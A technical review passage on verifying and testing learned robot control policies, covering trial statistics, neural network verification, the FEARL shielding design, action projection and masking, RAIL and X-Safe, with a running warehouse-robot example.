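The formulas assume independent trials under the same conditions as the real work. Suppose a robot is tested by picking up each of six boxes ten times. If a box's shape and surface largely decide whether the robot can hold it, the 60 trials provide little more evidence than six would. With six successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Abuelsamen recommends testing more objects instead of repeating trials on the same ones, with 93 different objects for a claim accurate to about ten percentage points. Of the 40 surveyed papers that reported how many unfamiliar objects were tested, half reported ten or fewer.

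Automatic scoring can distort large tests. Gao and colleagues report that the 850-trial station went into use once its success detector was more than 95% accurate. That is accurate enough to compare policies that succeed 50% and 70% of the time. But if such a detector misses even a few per cent of dropped boxes, or wrongly reports drops in 1% of good trials, its errors can exceed the 0.1% rate the engineers want to verify. They would have to review the recordings or weigh the gripper's load.

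Simulators make it easy to run many tests, but they can overestimate or underestimate a policy's real success rate. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Matching the simulator more closely to the real setup helps. In one study that Gao's group describes, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.92 across six versions of a policy and three types of task. A correlation this high means that the simulator ranks policies well, but the real failure rate can still be several times the simulated one.

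Testers can correct a simulator by running some of the same trials on the real robot. According to Abuelsamen, this saves up to a quarter of the real trials if the paired results agree closely, and none if they are unrelated. A 0.1% limit would still require thousands of real trials.

Conditions can also change after the test. When Vincent's group placed another red object in view of the ice-pouring arm, the arm succeeded in only 4 of 50 trials. In simulation, recolouring objects and backgrounds badly affected some skills but hardly affected others, and the researchers could not explain why. Gao and colleagues cite a policy whose success rate fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when the camera's position changed.

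People may not notice the change that makes a skill fail. Kress-Gazit's group had a policy that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 trials. After they reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed in all eight trials from the same starting positions. If the success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about one in 4,400. The warehouse engineers could detect a drop this large by repeating a few fixed trials every week.

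### Skills in sequence

A delivery combines many skills, so small failure rates add up. If a delivery has ten steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole delivery succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10), which means about 29 failures in a shift of 300 deliveries. For the whole delivery to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Modest tests of individual skills are therefore weak evidence that a whole task will succeed. If each of the ten skills passes the 59-trial test, each might still fail 5% of the time, and at least one might fail in 40% of deliveries. Verifying that every skill succeeds 99.9% of the time would take about 30,000 trials in total. Testing whole deliveries against a 1% failure limit takes 299 trials, but the result applies only to that sequence of skills.

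Testing whole deliveries also shows how one step affects the next. Gao and colleagues explain that overall success depends on how often each stage succeeds once the robot has reached it. Suppose the testers always start the placing skill with a box held straight, but in real deliveries the picking skill leaves one box in five crooked. If the robot drops half of the crooked boxes, it will fail in 10% of placements despite a perfect test score.

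### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the exact version tested. Retraining a network may make it better at picking up sacks but worse at picking up boxes. Changes outside the network can also alter performance, and Gao's group lists the control frequency, the shape of the gripper and the scaling of the network's outputs as examples. The approval should therefore record the software, settings and hardware together, and any change to them should suspend the approval until engineers have assessed the effect.

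If the warehouse receives a new policy every month, repeating the full test for a 0.1% limit on dropped boxes requires about 36,000 trials per year. The engineers could first run the old and new versions on the same boxes in the same positions. Abuelsamen estimates that 57 matched pairs of trials are enough to detect a 20-percentage-point difference in success rate. A test of that size would catch a badly broken update, but not a rise in dropped boxes from 0.1% to 1%.

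Frequent updates also give a bad version more chances to pass by luck. If developers submit 20 versions that are all slightly worse than the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The engineers can use a stricter confidence level for each test, or require developers to explain and fix a failure before submitting another version.

Some faults will appear only once the robot is in use. Azuki Kim proposes tracking the success rate over the latest 100 cycles, with a warning if it falls by 5% and a critical alarm if it falls by 10%. This would probably detect a gripper that has started to slip. It is much less sensitive to rare accidents, because a robot that collides in 1% of deliveries has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 deliveries without a collision.

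## Proving a learned policy safe over part of its inputs

Engineers can find some rare faults before they occur by analysing the policy's network mathematically. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer a simulated robot to a target in a simple two-dimensional world. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials. The researchers then used a *neural network verifier*, software that checks a network's output for every input in a region. For each of the five policies, it found inputs that would make the robot drive into a wall.

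### What a verifier asks

The engineers specify a region of inputs P and a set of forbidden outputs Q. For a network N, the verifier then determines whether

there is an input x in P for which N(x) is in Q.

For the warehouse robot, P could contain every input in which the front sensor reads less than 0.2 m, and Q every output that selects "drive forward". If no x in P produces an output in Q, the network obeys the rule throughout P. Otherwise, an exact verifier returns an x that breaks it.

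Many verifiers work by calculating bounds on the output and splitting the region when the bounds are too loose. Suppose x is a sensor reading scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a tiny network scores turning higher than driving forward by a margin of

y = 0.1 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The engineers want to prove that y is always positive. The second term lies between 0 and 1 and the third between 0 and 0.5, so bounding them separately shows only that y is at least −0.4. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5. In the lower half, the third term is zero, so y is at least 0.1. In the upper half, the second term is at least 0.5 and the third is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.1.

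### Why whole robot models are out of reach

Each max(0, ·) in the example is a *ReLU*, a common type of network unit that is either off or active. A network with 64 of them can have up to 2^64 combinations of off and active units, or about 18 billion billion. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

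Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is fast on average for every network after a little random noise is added to the network's parameters. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer, so the hard cases do not all depend on weights that line up exactly. The result concerns the worst networks an adversary could choose, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

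*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives exact algorithms whose running time grows roughly as N^((ℓ−1)d), where N is the size of the problem in bits, d is the number of inputs and ℓ is the number of layers. Doubling the number of inputs roughly squares that running time if the number of layers stays the same.

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) summarise the most recent one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One long-standing test uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (2017) had already analysed these networks with an early verifier. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks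 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2025 competition also included image transformers, a type of network that many VLAs also use, but cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

The largest network in that competition had 138 million parameters, so size alone does not rule out verification. But the properties tested on that network concerned small changes to the pixels of particular images. A useful rule for a VLA would have to cover every image in which a person stands in front of the robot, and nobody can describe that set as simple ranges of pixel values.

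Verifiers can also be wrong. Three of the seven tools in the 2025 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found that some counterexamples broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Engineers should therefore verify a rule with some margin if the robot's processor differs from the one that ran the verifier.

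### Dividing the inputs into regions

Engineers cannot tell from an "unsafe" verdict how much of a policy they can still use. Corsi, Amir and colleagues analysed hundreds of policies and found none that was safe for every input. They therefore divided the inputs into regions and ran a shield only in those where they had not verified the policy as safe, a method they call *verification-guided shielding*.

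To find the regions, they used ε-ProVe, an algorithm from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). It draws about 3,500 random inputs from a box, meaning a range of values for each input variable. It labels the box safe if the network obeys the rule for all of them, and unsafe if the network breaks the rule for all of them. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half, down to a minimum size.

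The reasoning is the same as for a test run without failures, applied to inputs instead of trials. If more than 0.5% of a box breaks the rule, the chance that 3,500 samples all miss the violations is less than 0.995^3500, or about one in 42 million. Sampling is also fast. For one small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%.

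But a box labelled safe can still contain violations, so Corsi's team rechecked the safe boxes with an exact verifier, Marabou. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in the two-dimensional world. They skipped the recheck in a more realistic robot navigation task to save time.

In the two-dimensional world, the shield then had to run in only 29% to 45% of steps. An episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute with a shield that always ran as with no shield, and 13 to 22 times as long with the new method.

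### Giving a small network the final choice

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies this method to robots controlled by large models. Its design, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), splits the policy into two networks.

1. A large *controller*, which may be a VLA, reads the camera image and the instruction. It produces a summary of between 12 and 128 numbers, each forced to lie between −1 and 1.
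2. A small *safety module* reads the summary together with a few simple safety sensors. In the indoor task these are 11 distances from a laser scanner, each between 0 and 3 m.
3. The safety module, which has two layers of 32 units, selects the action. Indoors, it can turn left, turn right or drive forward.
4. Before deployment, ε-ProVe divides the safety module's inputs into certified and uncertified regions.
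5. While the robot runs, it carries out actions from the certified region unchanged. In the uncertified region, a shield checks each action against the rules and replaces it if necessary.

The VLA version uses a model with about 256 million parameters, while its safety module has only about 2,000. Every number in the summary has fixed limits, so the verifier can treat the summary as another set of inputs, regardless of what the numbers mean or how the controller calculated them.

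A rule must hold for every possible summary. Suppose the VLA mistakes a person for an open doorway and its summary favours driving forward. If the safety module satisfies the rule "never drive forward when the three front distances are below 0.2 m" for all summaries, this mistake cannot make it drive forward at those distances. With ε-ProVe the guarantee is slightly weaker, because the algorithm samples summaries too and could miss a few for which the module breaks the rule.

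### What the shield cost in simulation

Corsi, Kim and Fox tested FEARL in three simulated settings, one of them with two different controllers. The shield reduced violations to zero in all four cases.

| Task | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional world | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |
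| Indoors, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoors, off-the-shelf VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoors, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

The success rates show that a robot can still do its task when a tiny network makes the final choice. The researchers describe the shield's effect on performance as small, which is fair for three of the four cases. With the VLA, however, success fell by 11.9 percentage points, which would mean about 36 more failures in a shift of 300 deliveries.

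The VLA version lost the most, even though it had a larger certified share than the other indoor version. The shield replaced the VLA version's actions more than nine times as often as the other's, so the certified share was a poor guide to how often the shield would intervene.

### Certified volume and actual visits

The percentages measure volume, as if every combination of inputs were equally likely. But a robot encounters some combinations far more often than others. The warehouse robot, for example, spends much of its day in aisles with a shelf close on either side.

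Corsi, Kim and Fox link volume to visits with a bound:

share of steps in the uncertified region ≤ D × uncertified volume.

D is the highest density of the robot's visits anywhere in the input domain, divided by the density if it visited every part equally. For the custom indoor controller, 21.1% of the domain's volume is uncertified. If the robot visited all inputs equally, D would be 1 and at most 21.1% of steps would fall in the uncertified region. When D is about 4.7 or higher, the bound is no longer below 100% and gives no information. If a robot spends half its time in 1% of the domain, D is at least 50.

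A second bound covers violations that the sampling missed:

share of steps with a violation ≤ 0.005 × D × certified volume.

With D equal to 1, this allows violations in 0.39% of steps. The indoor robot makes four decisions a second, so the guarantee alone permits about one violation a minute. Violations were much rarer in the experiments, but engineers who want to rely on the certificate would have to measure where their robot goes.

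A third bound limits the reward lost by using the shield, but it multiplies the uncertified volume by the number of steps. For an indoor run of 500 steps, the bound on the loss is 105 times the maximum reward, even when D is 1.

The paper describes these percentages as shares of the input domain, but the five indoor rules apply to only about 1% of all possible laser readings by volume, so a network that broke every rule would still be safe for about 99% of readings. Marzari and colleagues instead measure the safe share within the region where a rule applies, which is a much harder test. The 78.9% figure is easier to explain if it was measured that way, although dividing the whole domain too coarsely could also produce it.

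For rules as simple as these, a program could check every action directly with very little computation. Engineers would then do better to leave the shield on everywhere, because turning it off in certified regions would let through any violations that the sampling missed. The certificate would still help developers find inputs where the policy needs more training.

### Eighteen runs on a real robot

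The researchers also ran an indoor policy on a physical robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs (61.1%) and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal at the same rate but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%).

Zero collisions in 18 runs shows only that the true collision rate is below 15.3% at 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free tests. The comparison with the unshielded runs is stronger evidence that the shield helps. Assuming 18 runs of each kind, if the shield made no difference, all five collisions would happen in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time.

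The shield may still reduce task success, despite the equal success rates. Eleven successes in 18 runs are compatible with a true success rate from 36% to 83%, so a drop as large as the VLA's in simulation could easily go unnoticed.

The certificate for this policy covered 77.1% of inputs, but ε-ProVe drew only 100 samples per box to save time. The paper reports 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. By Marzari's formula, however, 100 samples without a violation give only 39% confidence that at most 0.5% of a single box is unsafe. For 97.6% confidence, the limit would have to be about 3.7%.

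On the physical robot, the shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more often than in any of the simulations. The robot therefore depended heavily on the shield and its sensor inputs.

### Rules and sensors

A verifier can prove that the network obeys a rule, but the rule may not be enough to prevent a collision. FEARL's indoor rules take effect at 0.2 m. The simulated robot's top speed is only 0.25 m/s, but the warehouse robot, moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², needs 0.25 m to stop. Its engineers would have to derive the threshold from the braking distance, as in the earlier safe-set calculations.

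The indoor rules also have gaps. Each applies only when at least two neighbouring laser distances are short. The 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, which puts them about 6 cm apart at a distance of 0.2 m, so a table leg 4 cm wide can block only one of them and trigger no rule. If obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the rules forbid all three of the robot's actions (turning left, turning right and driving forward), so it would need a separate way to stop.

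Some requirements cannot be written in terms of these sensors. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of not placing a glass near the edge of a table, which requires the robot to recognise both the glass and the edge. Only the large controller has that information, and the verifier does not analyse the controller. For the warehouse robot, the method could cover a rule against driving into shelves, but not a rule against stacking a heavy box on a fragile one.

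The safety sensors also have to be accurate. In one run on the physical robot, the tracking system reported the wrong position. The robot got lost but still avoided obstacles, because its safety rules used only the laser scanner. In the outdoor task, the rules use the robot's position, so the same fault could send the robot across a boundary.

The safety module can receive a wrong distance even when the scanner works. To suppress noise, the software on the physical robot averages the last three to five scans, taken at about ten a second. If a foot appears 0.15 m ahead where there was 3 m of free space, a five-scan average stays above 0.2 m until all five scans include the foot, 0.4 seconds after it first shows up in a scan. By then, the warehouse robot, moving at 1 m/s, would have hit the foot.

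The software also replaces a missing reading with 3 m, the maximum distance, so a glass door that returns no laser light would look like open space. The robot could drive into it without breaking any verified rule. Replacing missing readings with zero would be safer, but the robot would then stop or turn away whenever a ray failed to return.

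## Enforcing the permitted set while the robot runs

Engineers must decide what the robot does when its policy proposes an action outside the verified safe set. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1 m/s towards a pallet 0.40 m away, and the policy proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s². In the braking example, the verified safe action set V(s) at this gap runs from −2 to about 0.87 m/s², so the robot must not carry out that action. Krasowski and colleagues divide the possible responses into replacement, projection and masking.

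### Replacement

With *replacement*, the robot carries out the proposed action a if it is in V(s), and otherwise a substitute ψ(s):

executed action = a if a ∈ V(s), otherwise ψ(s).

The substitute can be a fixed fallback action or a random action from V(s). If the fallback is full braking, the robot brakes at 2 m/s². A random choice could give any acceleration from −2 to 0.87 m/s², with an average of about −0.56 m/s².

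A fixed fallback takes the least computation because the software needs only one safe action, not the whole set. Random choice requires finding safe actions, which gets harder as the robot gets more joints. If half of each joint's range were safe, a random command for six joints would have only a 1 in 64 chance of being safe.

The substitute action may also have little to do with the policy's goal. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* that a large difference between the proposed and substitute actions can prevent the robot from completing its task. In the example, the policy proposes speeding up, but the robot brakes as hard as it can.

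### Projection

With *projection*, the robot carries out the safe action closest to the proposed one:

executed action = the b in V(s) that minimises ‖a − b‖.

Here the result is 0.87 m/s². Engineers can find the closest permitted action with a barrier function or a predictive controller. Kochdumper and colleagues instead calculate every state the robot could reach and track which actions lead to each one. They then exclude the actions that lead to states overlapping with obstacles, and a solver finds the closest remaining action.

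Projection tends to choose actions at the edge of the safe set. After a tenth of a second at 0.87 m/s², the warehouse robot's gap equals its braking distance, so its only safe action is full braking. Krasowski's group saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left a very small safe set. Rounding errors then made the solver report that no safe action existed. Projection therefore also needs a stored plan or a fallback.

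There may also be more than one closest safe action. If a post stands directly ahead, steering left and steering right may be equally close to the proposed action, and the robot could switch between them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

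### Masking

With *masking*, the policy can choose only among safe actions. This is simple for a short list of actions. Suppose the policy gives a 20% probability to full braking, 30% to holding speed and 50% to accelerating at 2 m/s². If only accelerating is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 40% and 60%.

For continuous actions, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe a *ray mask*, which shrinks the whole action space into the safe set:

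executed action = c + (λ_V/λ_A)(a − c).

Here c is the centre of the safe set, λ_V is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in the direction of a, and λ_A is the distance from c to the edge of the action space in the same direction. A later version measures from the zero action instead of c. In the example, the safe limit is 0.87 and the overall limit is 2, so the later version changes a proposal of 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.87/2, or about 0.66 m/s². Measuring from c gives about 0.59 m/s².

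Scaling also changes proposals that were already safe, such as 0.5 m/s², which becomes 0.22 m/s². Scaling from zero works only where the zero action is safe. For an arm controlled through changes in its joint angles, zero means staying still. For the warehouse base, zero acceleration means continuing at 1 m/s, which is already unsafe at a gap of 0.30 m, so its engineers would need the version that measures from the centre.

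Stolz and colleagues also tested two other masks. One has the policy output coordinates within a zonotope, so that every output corresponds to a safe action. The other cuts off the policy's probability distribution at the edge of the safe set. In four simulated tasks, all three masks led to faster learning and higher final rewards than training without a mask. But they all need a convex safe set, and Kochdumper's group points out that the real set often has a complicated shape. Engineers may have to use a smaller convex set inside it, which excludes some safe actions.

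The three methods leave the warehouse robot with very different options a tenth of a second later:

| Method | Acceleration carried out (m/s²) | Safe accelerations at the next step (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −2 | −2 to 1.44 |
| Projection | 0.87 | −2 only |
| Masking, scaled from zero | 0.66 | −2 to −1.74 |

Projection stays closest to the proposal but forces the robot to brake hard immediately afterwards.

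### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski's group compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave every method the same set of safe states. Replacement chose safe actions at random. The version of masking they tested was an early one for continuous actions, which required the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the action space. For the warehouse robot at 0.40 m, this would limit the safe set to accelerations between −0.87 and 0.87 m/s², ruling out hard braking.

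None of the verified methods violated the safety limits, while the unprotected policies still did after training had converged. The proofs predict this result because the simulated disturbances stayed within the assumed bounds.

Replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened less often than projection. The researchers advised against projection unless engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

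They also tested what the training program should record when the robot executes a different action from the one the policy proposed. Recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward gave the best results for both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the protected policies outperformed the average unprotected one. Recording the executed action instead helped projection but made replacement worse, probably because a random substitute is often an action the policy would hardly ever choose.

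The ranking may not carry over to a warehouse, because both tasks reward the policy for staying near a balance point, which is also the safest place to be. The random substitutes may not be the best choice elsewhere either. In an energy management study that Krasowski and colleagues cite, a fixed fallback performed better than random safe actions.

### When different proposals have the same result

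If the warehouse robot's policy trains with projection, every proposal from 0.87 to 2 m/s² at this gap leads to the same acceleration, next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. The training data therefore contain no evidence that proposing 0.9 m/s² is better than proposing 2 m/s².

Many learning algorithms train a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate the future reward of each action, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 0.87 the same value, so training would not adjust a policy that proposed 1.5, even if the best acceleration were 0.3.

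The size of the problem depends on where developers place the projection. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic has to learn its effect from data, or build it into the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. In the second arrangement, this rate of change is zero when the proposed action is above 0.87. With several action dimensions, training loses the part of the signal that points directly towards or away from the safe set. The problem is less severe when the projection is part of the environment, because the critic's errors can leave a slope for the policy to follow. For one family of algorithms, whose critic evaluates only states, the two arrangements provably train identical policies.

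Markgraf's group tested three remedies:

- **A reward penalty.** The program subtracts w‖a − b‖² from the reward, where b is the executed action and w sets the strength of the penalty.
- **A penalty on the policy update.** The same distance counts directly against the policy, without regard to later consequences. This can move the proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further in.
- **A penalty critic.** A separate network estimates future penalties, which can move the proposals well inside the safe set.

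On a quadrotor task with the projection in the environment, the reward penalty reduced the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 per run and improved the average total reward from −49.4 to −42.8. With the projection in the policy, the penalty critic improved the total from −66.3 to −44.3. But building the projection into the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

Penalties could be harmful in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal. With one algorithm, the unpenalised policy needed about 57 interventions per run and averaged a total reward of −19.5. The strongest penalty raised interventions to 100 and lowered the total reward to −56.1. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the conflict between safety and the task, since the shortest route passes close to the obstacles. In a task that involved controlling a building's battery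 and heat pump, a penalty eliminated interventions with one algorithm but lowered the total reward from −16.1 to −23.1.

The 2023 advice to penalise interventions therefore seems sound where the safest behaviour is also the most useful. But a warehouse robot has to work right beside shelves, so its engineers should try several penalty strengths, including none. They should also keep the shield after training, because a policy that has always relied on projection may keep proposing unsafe actions. The ray mask avoids aliasing because it always maps different proposals to different actions.

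### RAIL

Many robot arms learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward that developers could adjust. Enforcement then has to work on a finished policy. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, do this with a form of replacement for policies that plan 32 actions at a time:

1. While the robot carries out its current actions, the software predicts the state in which they will end.
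2. The policy plans from that state. The software calculates a region that encloses all the space the arm would sweep through during the first 8 or 16 actions.
3. If this region is free of obstacles, a second planner looks for a safe stopping manoeuvre that could follow.
4. If the planner finds one, the robot carries out the actions and the software stores the manoeuvre. If either check fails, the robot carries out the manoeuvre stored in the previous round.

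In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a can from among other objects and put it in a bin. Without RAIL, the policy succeeded in 78% of runs but collided in 27.2% of time steps. With RAIL, it succeeded in 68% of runs and never collided. Runs that succeeded without any violation rose from 58% to 68%, so the apparent loss in success came from runs in which the arm had succeeded by pushing things aside.

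This improvement did not occur with every policy. With a second type of policy, the share of safe successes fell from 62% to 58%. Across 32 policies with different settings, the change ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 16. Average results were better when the robot carried out 8 actions between checks instead of 16.

RAIL also almost doubled the first policy's average run length, from 723 to 1,385 steps. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy and the safety layer often worked against each other.

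### X-Safe

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses random sampling instead of RAIL's geometric proof, and masking instead of replacement. It works in *configuration space*, which has one dimension for each joint, so a single point describes the arm's whole pose.

1. The software starts with a small box around the current pose, containing every pose that the arm could reach in one step.
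2. It draws 1,024 random poses from the box, adds some close to the intended movement, and checks each for collisions in a simulator.
3. If too many collide, it searches along lines towards the colliding poses for the last free point, and cuts off the region beyond it with a flat boundary. It then samples what remains, up to 12 times in all.
4. Once few enough samples collide, the remaining region counts as safe, and the software scales the proposed movement to fit inside it.
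5. If the region never passes the test, a fallback moves the arm towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region, which usually takes it away from obstacles.

The method requires only a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings, so engineers can use it on another arm without designing a new barrier function. The researchers tested it in 200 simulated runs of RAIL's can-picking task and in 25 runs per setting on a real arm.

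| Setting | Success | Collisions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unprotected | 73.3% | 31.3% of time steps | 911 steps |
| Simulation, RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% of time steps | 1,245 steps |
| Simulation, X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% of time steps | 1,057 steps |
| Real arm, no obstacle | 64% | not applicable | 49 s |
| Real arm, obstacle, unprotected | 52% | every run | 54 s |
| Real arm, obstacle, X-Safe | 44% | none | 97 s |

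The times for the real arm are for successful runs only.

The simulated collision figures count time steps and not runs. With X-Safe, 0.04% of 1,057 steps is about 0.4 steps per run, or roughly 85 over all 200 runs. These could be 85 brief touches in different runs or a single long contact, so the figure does not show how many deliveries would have involved a collision. (The paper's text gives 0.02%, which would halve these numbers.)

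RAIL performed worse here than in its own paper, where it succeeded in 68% of runs and had no collisions. Beaudin and colleagues do not explain the difference. A method with hard guarantees should not collide if its model is right, so either the simulation violated one of RAIL's assumptions or the two papers counted collisions differently. The comparison is therefore better evidence that X-Safe works than that it beats RAIL by 13 percentage points.

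In tests on the real arm, a cylinder stood in the policy's usual path. The unprotected arm hit it in every run, sometimes lightly and sometimes hard enough to knock it over, and also hit the table in 8% of runs. With X-Safe there were no collisions in 25 runs, which puts the true collision rate below 11.3% with 95% confidence. Success fell from 52% without X-Safe to 44% with it, a difference of two runs (13 successes against 11) that could easily be chance.

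The researchers also estimated the cylinder's position from camera images and enlarged the simulated cylinder by 2 mm to allow for error. The arm had no collisions in another 20 runs. In a separate demonstration, a person deliberately steered an arm towards obstacles, and the software slowed the arm or moved it away.

### What X-Safe's guarantee assumes

X-Safe's guarantee concerns the share of a region's volume that is in collision:

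Pr(unsafe share of the region > ε) ≤ δ.

The researchers set ε to 2% and δ to 0.5%. For a sequence of n actions, the chance that at least one of the n regions exceeds the 2% limit is at most nδ, or 4% for eight actions.

Limiting the unsafe part of a region to 2% of its volume limits the chance of a collision to 2% only if the policy is equally likely to choose any point in the region. A policy that keeps reaching past an obstacle will mostly choose points on the obstacle's side, where the unsafe part is likely to be. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the arm takes only one action from each region, but that action can still fall in the unsafe part. Their better argument is that the measured collision rate was far below 2%. They also call for tests on more tasks, policies and robots.

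Even if the assumption holds, 2% is a weak limit, allowing about 21 steps in collision over a run of 1,057. The guarantee also requires at least 2 ln(1/δ)/(ετ²) samples, where τ is a setting of the statistical test. With the published τ of 0.5, that is about 2,120 samples, roughly twice the 1,024 listed. The formula is conservative, so the practical effect is probably small, but the stated confidence does not strictly follow from the listed settings.

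The guarantee also covers only regions that have passed the test, so it excludes the fallback movements. The simulator must contain every relevant object in the right place, and nothing may move during the step. X-Safe leaves moving people and hazards such as spilled liquid to future work. In a warehouse, it could therefore protect shelves and boxes, but workers would still need the speed and force limits described earlier.

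### Deadlocks and loops

A robot can obey all its safety limits and still make no progress because it is stuck in a *deadlock*. Suppose the warehouse robot stops 2 cm from a pallet and the policy keeps proposing to drive forward. The shield rejects the proposal and the robot stays where it is, so the camera image doesn't change and the policy makes the same proposal again. In the log, a deadlock appears as zero speed, an intervention at every step, and the same proposal and substitute repeated.

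The choice of fallback can largely determine how often this happens. X-Safe's fallback ran in only about 4% of simulated time steps, but replacing it with a plain stop cut the success rate from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck close to obstacles.

A fallback that moves away can cause a different problem, called *livelock*. On the real arm, X-Safe's remaining failures came from a loop in which the fallback moved the arm away from the cylinder and the policy moved it back. An alarm that checks only for zero speed would miss this, because the arm never stops. In the log, the policy and the fallback would alternate while the distance to the goal rose and fell without shrinking overall.

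Engineers can detect both faults by measuring progress. If the warehouse robot has not moved closer to its goal within ten seconds and the shield has intervened repeatedly, the software could plan a different route or call a person. Policies that include randomness may escape on their own. In one of RAIL's simulated runs, the policy generated one unsafe plan after another until it generated a safe one through a narrow gap. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the policy together with the safety layer, so that it learns how the layer will change its actions.

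### Reading the intervention rate

An *intervention rate* is the share of steps in which the robot takes an action other than the one the policy proposed. A high rate can result from a poor policy, an overly cautious checker, or simply a method that changes many safe actions. X-Safe intervened in 54.2% of simulated time steps and RAIL in 22.5%, but X-Safe completed more tasks. Masking slows the arm whenever an obstacle lies within one step in the direction of travel, even if the proposed movement would stop short of it. On the real arm, the intervention rate in successful runs was 71.2%.

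Rates from different methods are therefore hard to compare. The 2023 benchmark used a different definition for masking, based on how much the safe set shrank. Changes in the rate are more informative for one robot using one method. When Jung's group tested versions of a policy from different stages of training, the later versions needed noticeably fewer interventions, although nothing in the training rewarded safety. In the warehouse, a sudden rise in the rate could mean that someone has rearranged the shelves or that a sensor is dirty.

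A useful log also records the proposed action, the executed action and the limit that caused the change. A thousand corrections of 0.01 m/s² matter much less than ten full stops. Engineers can later recheck the rejected actions with a slower, more precise method to find out how many were actually safe.

### Checks that finish too late

An action that was safe when the check began may no longer be safe when the check finishes, because the robot keeps moving. Suppose the software measures a gap of 0.40 m and takes a tenth of a second to approve an acceleration of 0.87 m/s². During that time the robot continues at 1 m/s, so the gap shrinks to 0.30 m, and the robot should now be braking at 0.95 m/s² or more. If it instead accelerates as approved for a tenth of a second and then brakes fully, it hits the pallet at about 0.63 m/s.

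RAIL avoids this by checking each plan from the state in which it will begin. On a real arm, each plan took 0.42 seconds on average, which is acceptable if the current actions last longer and nothing else moves. RAIL assumes that all obstacles stay still, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.67 m in those 0.42 seconds.

The log should include the time from each sensor reading to the resulting motor command. Engineers need to look at the longest delays, because an average of 0.05 seconds can hide an occasional delay of 0.5 seconds. If a check misses its deadline, the robot should start the last stored fallback without waiting for the result.

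### Stops that cause harm

The log can also record a harmful stop as a success. Suppose the warehouse arm is pressing a worker's hand against a shelf when the shield detects the contact. If the fallback holds every joint still, the arm keeps pressing, while the log shows that the shield blocked an unsafe action and that the arm's speed is zero. To notice the problem, engineers would have to record contact forces and the load in the gripper for several seconds after each stop.

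A better fallback for this case would move the arm a few centimetres back along the path it has just taken, which was clear a moment ago. If braking would leave the base blocking a fire exit, the base could brake and then drive slowly to a marked waiting place. Each of these movements needs its own check, since a person may have stepped behind the arm or into the robot's way.

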